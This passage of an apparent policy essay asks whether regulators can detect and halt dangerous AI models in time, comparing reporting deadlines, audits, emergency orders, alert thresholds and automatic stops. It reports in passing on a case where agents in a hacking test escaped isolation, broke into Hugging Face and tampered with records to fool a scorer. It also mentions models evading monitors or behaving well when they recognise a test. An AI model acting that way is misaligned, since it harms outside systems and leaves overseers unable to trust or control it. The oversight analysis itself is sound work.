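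One person with a few thousand dollars could do this without waiting for any company to reorganize. Defenders do face slow organizational change, because they have to distribute updates and get everyone to install them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital cannot adapt in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

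Defenders can use the same models. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks that is overstated.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the protection against misuse outside the model rather than rely on slow adoption. An email service, for example, can filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, took a similar view after the Fable 5 suspension. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to carry out a ransomware attack on a test machine, and that governments should concentrate on making computers harder to attack. This is good advice, particularly for open-weight models, but hospitals and companies would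 have to do most of the work before an attack.

Attackers also face some delays. They have to choose a target, get into its network and avoid the people watching it, and AISI's simulation had no such defenders. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need materials and laboratory work as well as instructions. Even a harm that needs only one user may therefore come days, weeks or months after the release. The developer of a hosted model can use that time to find the misuse and cut off access, but if the model is open-weight, only the potential victims and the police can make use of the delay.

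## Can a regulator act within the time available?

Laws and proposals on advanced AI seldom set deadlines for governments to act. Most of their deadlines apply to developers, who may have to show officials a model before release or report an incident within a certain number of days. These deadlines affect the response time, I + E + D + X, because a regulator cannot assess a model it has not seen or an incident it has not heard about.

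### Thirty days before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, required federal agencies to design a voluntary review of powerful AI models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a first group of users whom the government helps select.

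Assessment (E) and decision (D) both have to fit into those 30 days. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and an assessment of that length would leave two days to decide. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that an earlier, unsigned draft of the order allowed 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That would end a four-week assessment halfway through. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days or none, and the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence.

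The review covers only models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones do. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be reviewed. Companies can also use a model internally before the review, so their staff may have worked with it for weeks by the time officials see it.

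Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. The White House has no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The public does not know which models it covers or what its thresholds are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it guarantees officials any minimum amount of time.

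### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its first deadline can fall well before a model's release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice could arrive while the model is still in training. The Commission would learn from the notice that the model exists and is large, but would have to investigate to find out what it can do.

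Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act sets no deadline for that decision, so D could be a day or a year.

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time of release, or in some circumstances up to 15 working days later. A report that arrives on release day is too late to affect the release. Signatories also agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for the theft of a model's weights.

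These rules mainly apply to models that a developer puts on the European market. They might not apply to a research prototype that only a few employees use, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### A report comes after the incident

California's *SB 53* is already in force. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

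The reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and in California most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three such kinds. For example, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or injury. Goodwin describes another kind that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

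The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under the first three definitions. Some of the agents tampered with the record of their actions, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that meets the fourth definition.

Two federal proposals define an incident more broadly. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft, counts any loss of control and any failure of a model's safeguards. It keeps California's 15-day deadline. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that grew out of the draft, also counts any loss of control, but it allows 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

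At OpenAI, the difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline would have mattered. If the deadline had been counted from June 27, when staff found the agents' messages, a 15-day limit would have made the report due on July 12, in the middle of the break-in at Hugging Face. A 72-hour limit would have made it due on June 30, nine days before the agents entered the first outside system, which is just enough time for a week's assessment and a day's decision.

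But the staff on call did not think the test needed to stop, so they probably would not have reported a loss of control. If the reporting period had started on July 5, when they found that agents had taken over an internal service, even a 72-hour deadline would have left the regulator only one day to act.

A short reporting deadline depends on a definition of what to report that people can apply under pressure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

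SB 53 has one requirement that applies even without an incident. Developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. At OpenAI, 58 days passed between the agents' first message and their first outside intrusion. A quarterly filing would have had about a 64 percent chance of falling within those 58 days, but only about a 13 percent chance of falling in the 12 days after the June 27 alert. The filing would have helped only if its writers had known about the messages and thought them worth mentioning.

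### Audits and emergency orders

The Great American AI Act draft would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside auditor every six months. The FRONTIER Act calls for a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety policy. For the very largest developers, it adds outside assessments, at least every six months, of whether their precautions are adequate. The assessor can report more often.

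If a new finding overturns an earlier assessment, the assessor has seven days to say so. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the assessor has another seven to judge the response. The exchange, including the initial report, can take four weeks. In an emergency, the assessor must instead refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, internal use or release. The Secretary can do this before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order lasting 90 days, and renew it, but only with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill,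 most of E therefore comes after the halt and doesn't add to the response time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut a model down. They would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider a shutdown order and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

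The government could give such an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The order could sometimes come before any deaths or large losses, because a model interfering with a lawful shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor would also count as an incident. But the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply.

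Neither bill is law. Both date from July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act still with House committees. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

| Rule | Binding? | Main time limits | Terms affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No | Up to 30 days' access before the first outside release | E and D |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Notice within two weeks; no limit on the Commission's decision | I and D |
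| EU Code of Practice | No | Risk report around release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | I |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Internal-use reports every 3 months; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours | I |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incidents in 72 hours | I |
| Great American AI Act | No, a draft | Audits every 6 months; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours | I |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Assessments every 6 months; incidents in 72 hours; halt before full assessment | I, E and D |
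| AI Kill Switch Act | No, a bill | Incidents in 15 days; shutdown capability | I and X |

Reporting deadlines appear under I because they have the same effect as a gap between inspections. A regulator that relies on the developer to report problems has to wait until the developer notices one, and then for as long as the law allows for reporting it.

A federal law could also create a temporary gap in incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act draft would restrict state laws for three years. The draft gives the federal agency 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If state rules stopped applying on the first day, there might be no working system for routine reports for about six months, long enough to make and release a new model. Khan warns of a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal.

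### Six hazards compared

The table below applies the test W > I + E + D + X to six hazards. The aircraft crack is the invented example from earlier, and most other figures come from real cases. For AI, the one-week assessment is based on the time the British and American testers took with Kimi K3, and the four-week assessment on the time METR had with GPT-5. The one-day decision matches the suspension of Fable 5. The two-week decision is an assumption, roughly the time Anthropic and officials later spent reviewing the evidence.

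| Hazard | W | I | E | D | X | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor corrosion | 18 months to over 4 years | 2 years | 1 month (assumed) | Up to 4 months | 36 hours | Only if it is slow |
| Aircraft fatigue crack | 10 years | 5 years | Days (assumed) | Hours (assumed) | None | Yes |
| Aircraft design fault | 132 days after the first crash | None | 5 weeks | 14 weeks | Hours (assumed) | No |
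| Hosted model before release | 4 to 6 weeks | None to 6 months | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 day to 2 weeks | Hours | Only with immediate access |
| Model in internal use | 12 to 58 days | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 day to 2 weeks | Hours to 10 days | No |
| Open-weight model before publication | None to 11 days | None | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 day to 2 weeks | Hours, if the developer agrees | Rarely |

When corrosion is fast, term I fails because two years between refuellings is too long by itself. At Davis-Besse the corrosion was slower, and term E failed instead.

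For the fatigue crack, a regulator can act with almost five years to spare if engineers have estimated W correctly, but their estimate before the UPS crash was wrong.

With the 737 MAX, D was the slow term. Even the 14-week figure makes the regulator's response look better than it was, because only the second crash prompted the grounding, and a regulator could not have counted on 132 days between crashes.

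For the hosted model, W runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous ability to the release. It was about four weeks for GPT-6 Astra, counting from OpenAI's announcement in early August, and six for Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its first internal use. Tests during training might have revealed the danger sooner. With immediate access, a regulator needs eight days to six weeks, so it may or may not finish in time. E takes up most of that period, and testers already say they are getting less time before release.

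Internal use is harder for a regulator to monitor because there is no release date to plan a check around. OpenAI could just have completed a ten-day shutdown within the 12 days after its own alert, but an outsider waiting for the next quarterly report would probably have learned of the danger too late.

A regulator can have no time to act if the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights without showing the model to anyone first. With Kimi K3, the fastest assessment and decision would have taken eight of the 11 days, but X depended on the developer's consent.

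### Between two audits

Audits six months apart can miss a model altogether. Suppose a developer starts pretraining the day after an audit. Pretraining takes three months, at the low end of outsiders' estimates for the largest runs. Reinforcement learning takes another month, which is an assumption, and internal use lasts six weeks, as it did with Mythos Preview:

91 + 30 + 42 = 163 days

The next audit comes on day 182, almost three weeks after the release.

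If pretraining takes four months, the total is about 194 days and at least one audit has to fall somewhere in that period. It could easily fall in the first weeks of pretraining, when there would be nothing dangerous to find. What matters is whether an audit falls in the period when the danger is detectable and the model is still unreleased. Suppose that period is the 42 days of internal use. With a one-week assessment, a one-day decision and a few hours to carry it out, the response time is

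I + E + D + X ≈ 182 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 190 days

In the worst case, the regulator is therefore 148 days late. An audit has to begin in the first 34 of the 42 days to be in time. If audits fall at random relative to the developer's schedule, the chance of that is 34/182, or about 19 percent.

Auditing every 34 days would be just frequent enough. But if the assessment takes four weeks and the decision two, those steps use up all 42 days, and no audit schedule would work. A developer may also release more than one model between audits. Mythos Preview and its successor came out nine weeks apart.

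The six-month gap is only the worst case, because the draft also asks auditors for ongoing verification, and the regulator could demand extra audits or continuous oversight. Auditors also examine the company's procedures, so even an auditor who never sees a particular model might discover that the company's tests are too weak to catch a dangerous one. But the draft relies on fines and court orders to make developers comply, and going to court would add to D.

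### How quickly can a government judge a model?

Even a regulator with immediate access needs people who can use it. Khan writes that the US government lacks the access to models, the testing methods and the developers' talent that an evaluation requires. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI. The government has classified intelligence and weapons experts, but using them would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

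The shortage would matter a great deal under OpenAI's proposal for a mandatory government evaluation before release. Khan explains that the evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would have much less effect than a capable one, even with the same legal role. Khan also points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government team might manage them faster than a new industry of private assessors.

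In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI says it thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously for every kind of danger. It proposes starting with government examiners and bringing in private ones later, because it sees no healthy market for private examiners today.

Money would help. The draft Great American AI Act proposes $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal evaluator, from 2027 to 2029, and would let it pay experts more than the usual government salary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That is about $20 million a year for each of the five developers, though CAISI would have many other duties.

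Setting up the licensing system also takes time. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the very largest developers then have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire an assessor. The first assessment might come 18 months or more after the bill became law. If the length of hacking task a model can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.

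Yet governments can act quickly without any of this. The US government ordered Fable 5 offline about a day after a senior official heard of a weakness whose seriousness experts disputed. ARI says that the administration is now "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". However, a lack of staff makes officials more likely to decide wrongly when they act fast.

Suppose officials receive 20 alarms a year about released models, and one is real. After a day's review, they halt the model in 90 percent of real cases and 20 percent of false ones. They will probably stop the dangerous model, but also about four harmless ones a year. If each halt lasts 18 days, as Fable 5's did, users lose about 70 days of access to harmless models. A four-week assessment might reduce false halts to one a year, but the dangerous model would stay in use for those four weeks.

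The case for the faster method depends on how much damage a dangerous model could do in a month and how soon officials correct their mistakes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken provisional order could last 45 days, about half as long as any recent model has stayed ahead of its competitors. ARI would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That would protect developers better, but officials would have to go to court before they had finished testing the model, even if they took only a week, as testers did with Kimi K3.

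## What would give a regulator more warning?

Some proposals would lengthen the lead time, W, by raising the alarm earlier or by keeping a new model away from places where it could do harm. Others would shorten part of the response time, I + E + D + X. All of them have drawbacks, usually false alarms or delays for the developer.

### Setting the alarm lower

A regulator can lengthen W by setting the alert threshold further below the danger threshold. Suppose that measured ability doubles at a steady rate from one leading model to the next, and that the danger threshold is m times as high as the alert threshold. Then

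warning = doubling time × log₂(m)

where log₂(m) is the number of doublings between the two thresholds. If m is 4, ability has to double twice. That takes eight months if each doubling takes four months, but only four months if each takes two.

METR usually measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which makes the warning 7.2 months when m is 4.

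A single unusually good model can eliminate nearly all of this warning. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A jump of that size would cut eight months of warning to one month, and 7.2 months to about six days. Even a one-week assessment followed by a one-day decision takes longer than six days.

A regulator can also calculate the margin it needs from its response time. The table is based on four assumptions: a doubling time of 3.6 months, a possible jump of seven months, a four-week assessment and a two-week decision.

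| How often the regulator tests | Warning needed | How many times higher the danger threshold must be |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 8.4 months | 5 |
| Every two weeks | 8.8 months | 5.5 |
| Every three months | 11.4 months | 9 |
| Every six months | 14.4 months | 16 |

Frequent tests therefore let the regulator set the alarm much closer to the danger, though continuous testing would gain little over fortnightly testing. Epoch AI's estimate of the Mythos jump ranged up to 13 months. A regulator that planned for the worst case, as NAVAIR's engineers do, would need a margin of about 17 months even with fortnightly tests.

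An alarm set far below the danger threshold may go off so early that it is hard to act on. Suppose the threshold were the ability to do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. A margin of 16 would put the alarm at a sixteenth of that, or 10 hours, and METR estimated that Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026. The regulator would then have to keep companies on alert for a year or more while they released several models that were probably harmless.

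### How reliable is the doubling time?

The formula's result depends on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the 7.2 months of warning might be anywhere from about 6.5 to 7.9 months.

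The time horizons themselves were less dependable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's figures were too low by that factor, an alarm based on them would sound 1.2 doublings, or more than four months, late.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the alert and danger thresholds fell on either side of an easy stretch like the first, a model could get from one to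 the other sooner than the formula predicts.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts exaggerate the pace of progress. He compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks AI completes inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A regulator may therefore have more time than METR's trend suggests if the dangerous ability resembles messy everyday research. The comparison is less reassuring about hacking, because AI agents have already broken into real companies.

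The pace can also change after a regulator has chosen its margin. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of METR's research at Anthropic, reports that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. An eight-month margin set at the old pace would have shrunk to about four months, with a range of 2.7 to 6.2 months.

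### How late do tests detect a dangerous ability?

An AI model can cross the alert threshold without any test detecting it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late detection is likely to be.

They place all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe. As an AI system moves up the scale, it passes levels at which tests might reveal its abilities, and testers judge it by the highest level they have detected. Suppose the tests have the same detection rate, k, all along the scale. If the threshold is at level y* and the system has reached level y, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

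e^(−k(y − y*))

The chance of a miss falls as the system moves further past the threshold, because more tests could then reveal it.

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a detection rate of 2, testers notice the crossing half a unit late on average. With a rate of 0.5, they notice it about 1.5 units late, and they miss it entirely nearly a tenth of the time.

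The results are much worse when few tests cover the most severe dangers. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set of tests misses the crossing altogether 40 percent of the time. If the threshold is also well above level 6, even the better set misses the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

Lowering the threshold helps because the system then has to get past more tests unnoticed. By the same formula, lowering it from 5 to 3 would cut the weaker set's chance of a miss from 40 percent to about 15 percent. Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing new tests between the level that AI has reached and the more severe levels above it. Otherwise a system can reach a level that nobody has prepared tests for.

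Their units don't correspond to a fixed length of time. If one unit were one doubling of ability, a lag of 1.5 units would last 5.4 months at METR's current rate and use up three-quarters of the warning from a margin of 4.

The numbers are only illustrations, and Bova and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that tests never raise false alarms. But they warn that testers facing a deadline may dismiss an early sign of danger as a false alarm and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

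Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is a real example of late detection. Under its July 2026 safety policy, a model crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that research.

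By the end of the month, Anthropic had said that it met the threshold, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). That was about a year after the start of the faster period that METR identified. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because nobody can recognize a change of pace until several new models have come out.

### Testing by computation instead of by date

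A regulator can shorten I by requiring a test after a set amount of training computation instead of a set number of days. Suppose a training run lasts 120 days and the developer triples the number of chips halfway through. If the original chips do one unit of computation a day, tests every 30 days would be 30 units apart in the first half of the run and 90 units apart in the second. Tests every 30 units would fall on days 30 and 60, and then every 10 days.

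Some early company policies tied testing to multiples of computation instead of fixed amounts. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that also counts gains from better training methods. Google DeepMind's first policy, from 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase.

Tests scheduled at multiples of computation are far apart late in a run. In a 120-day run at constant speed, tests at fourfold steps might fall on days 7.5, 30 and 120, with 90 days between the last two. This spacing makes sense if ability grows by about the same amount each time computation multiplies by a given factor, as the science and coding scores of Microsoft's model did, but it is much too wide for an ability that appears abruptly.

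Spacing tests more closely does not shorten E, and training continues while the testers work. After the developer in the example triples its chips, the run would advance 21 units during a one-week assessment, most of the way to the next test. The developer could pause the run for each test. Eight one-day pauses would lengthen the run from 120 days to 128. But only automated tests can finish in a day, so trials with people would still come late.

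According to Constantin, Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Companies would then assess a model before staff came to rely on it, but a training run can last for months between those two points. Tests at set intervals of computation would fill the gap.

### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside tester who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Like other forms of continuous supervision, embedding an evaluator brings I close to zero and may shorten E.

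In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. The company is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with desks and computers at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

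If evaluators like these had seen OpenAI's alert of June 27 and recognized what it meant, they would have had 12 days to persuade the company to stop its test. But at Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors saw the signs and did not understand them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly says that AI evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

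Critics doubt that embedded evaluators can stay independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants who had lived with or dated people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest. The NRC has rules to prevent such ties between its resident inspectors and plant staff.

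Friendship did not keep METR from criticizing Anthropic's risk report in the same month that METR's staff moved in. METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem for the timing of a halt. Its staff can warn Anthropic but cannot order it to stop, so they shorten D only if the company listens. Gyges notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR does have. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators by law, which could at least protect their access.

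Secrecy can also lengthen the response time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the missing evidence had mattered.

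An official who read only the public version would have to trust METR or repeat its work, which could take months. The official could avoid this by seeing the full evidence in confidence, but the regulator would then have to guard secrets worth a great deal to the company's competitors.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

A compulsory wait adds directly to W, because it postpones the moment when a new model could do a particular kind of harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on November 30, proposes five principles for a new law, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic is trying out a short version, in which it waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails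 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this a small first step.

Fourteen days is enough for a one-week assessment and a one-day decision, but not for the four-week assessment and two-week decision, which take 42 days. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That would leave at least 18 days to spare after the slower assessment and decision. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

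The wait covers only one use of the model. Staff could still use it for other work, where it might break into systems or misuse its access. A wait after training also would not prevent harm during training, such as when one of OpenAI's agents used an outsider's credentials in May. The rule would have to define when training ends, since RL can continue after staff start using a model.

How far a wait would set the company back depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the new model made research 20 percent faster than its predecessor does, then during a 90-day wait the company would do 90 days' work instead of 108. Making up the missing 18 days' work would take 15 days with the new model. A 14-day wait would set the company back a little over two days. But if the new model doubled the speed of research, the 90-day wait would set it back 45 days. The company would therefore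 lose the most time when AI is speeding up its own development, which is when there is the most acceleration to worry about.

One company would find it hard to wait alone. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A law that applied to every American company would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic rivals. It would not bind Chinese developers, and the lead over them may be smaller than Amodei thinks, since Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind.

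Amodei hopes that rivals will follow voluntarily, because researchers prefer to work for companies with good safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Recruiting this way may spread measures that are easy to adopt, but a company that expects to lose 45 days by copying this one has a strong reason not to.

Anthropic has also delayed models in other ways. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. Like a staged release, these delays give testers more time with a finished model.

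### Approval before a training run

If a training run needs a regulator's approval before it begins, the regulator decides before there is a model that could do harm. A halt at this point also leaves no weights to steal.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can postpone a training run on its own initiative. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson's article instead describes a delay to a model's release. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. If the company is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

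The delay gave Anthropic time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work. Preparation like this gives a regulator more time, because well-guarded weights are harder to steal and better monitoring reveals problems earlier.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a sacrifice the delay was. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and would use the time to develop them further, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would speak out if the pause were fake. An embedded evaluator could check what the company's computers were doing during the pause.

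Johnson reports that Amodei is open to a law that would slow AI development, either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking a company's new models until it has suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option because a company could shorten its wait by making its technology safer. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted.

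When a regulator decides whether to approve a training run, it has no new model to test. It can examine the previous model, the company's security and its plans for testing, and it can forecast the new model's loss fairly well, but it cannot reliably forecast which dangerous abilities the model will have. If it approves every run whose paperwork is in order, it may approve one that goes wrong. If it demands proof of safety, it may never approve any. Barnett and Thiergart would accept the second outcome when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. Amodei thinks a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

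Approval is more useful if it comes with conditions. Before the run, the regulator and the developer can agree on the alert thresholds, the tests, and what the developer must do if a model fails a test. A six-week approval process need not delay the run by six weeks, because the developer can apply while still preparing the chips and data.

### Stopping automatically

A developer could set limits that automatically stop a training run or a test, much as a reactor's protection system shuts down the reactor. Either might stop if a model's score crossed the alert threshold, if its loss fell well below the forecast, or if an agent meant to be isolated reached the internet. Experts would do most of the assessing and deciding in advance, which would cut both E and D to almost nothing for the dangers they had foreseen.

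OpenAI's experience in the summer makes a good case for rules that require a test to stop. A rule against continuing any test in which isolated agents exchanged messages would have halted OpenAI's by June 27, when staff knew about the messages but let the test continue. Under the company's new limit, a person still makes the decision but has only 30 minutes to rule out a real problem.

An automatic stop also needs a rule for starting again. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after the July 5 shutdown, and the agents soon got out again. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga, 2023) had proposed a stricter procedure. A developer pauses certain research whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. The developers analyse the ability, take precautions and resume only when the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

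A stop can work only if someone is taking measurements that would trigger it. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside researchers began testing its oversight of AI agents, though the company now does. The agents must also be unable to alter the measurements, because a stop that relied on a record they could falsify might not be triggered.

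### The cost of false alarms

Frequent tests and automatic stops make false alarms a practical problem. Suppose a developer tests a harmless model every two weeks, and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year's 26 tests is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 percent, and the average is 1.3 a year.

One developer could tolerate that many false alarms. If each alarm stopped work for a week, the developer would lose about nine days a year. But under a scheme like Alaga's, an alarm at one company also stops related work at the others. Five leading developers would have an average of 6.5 false alarms a year between them, so each would lose about 45 days, and companies would soon press for less sensitive tests.

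A regulator could require a second test to confirm the first before ordering a halt. If the two tests were independent, both would raise a false alarm only 0.25 percent of the time, which would reduce the chance of a false halt in a year to about 6 percent. However, the second test adds to E and makes a real danger easier to miss. If each test detects a dangerous model 90 percent of the time, both do so only 81 percent of the time.

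A developer could avoid the extra risk from waiting by stopping first and testing again during the stop. If the second test took a day, false alarms would cause about 1.3 days of stoppage a year, plus an occasional longer stop when both tests were wrong. This works best for a training run or an internal test, where few people depend on the model and the developer can resume from the last checkpoint. A one-day interruption to a model that hospitals were using would be much harder to justify.

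The second test also has to differ from the first. If a setup mistake caused a false alarm, repeating the same test would probably produce it again. Likewise, a model that recognized the first test and behaved well would probably recognize an exact copy.
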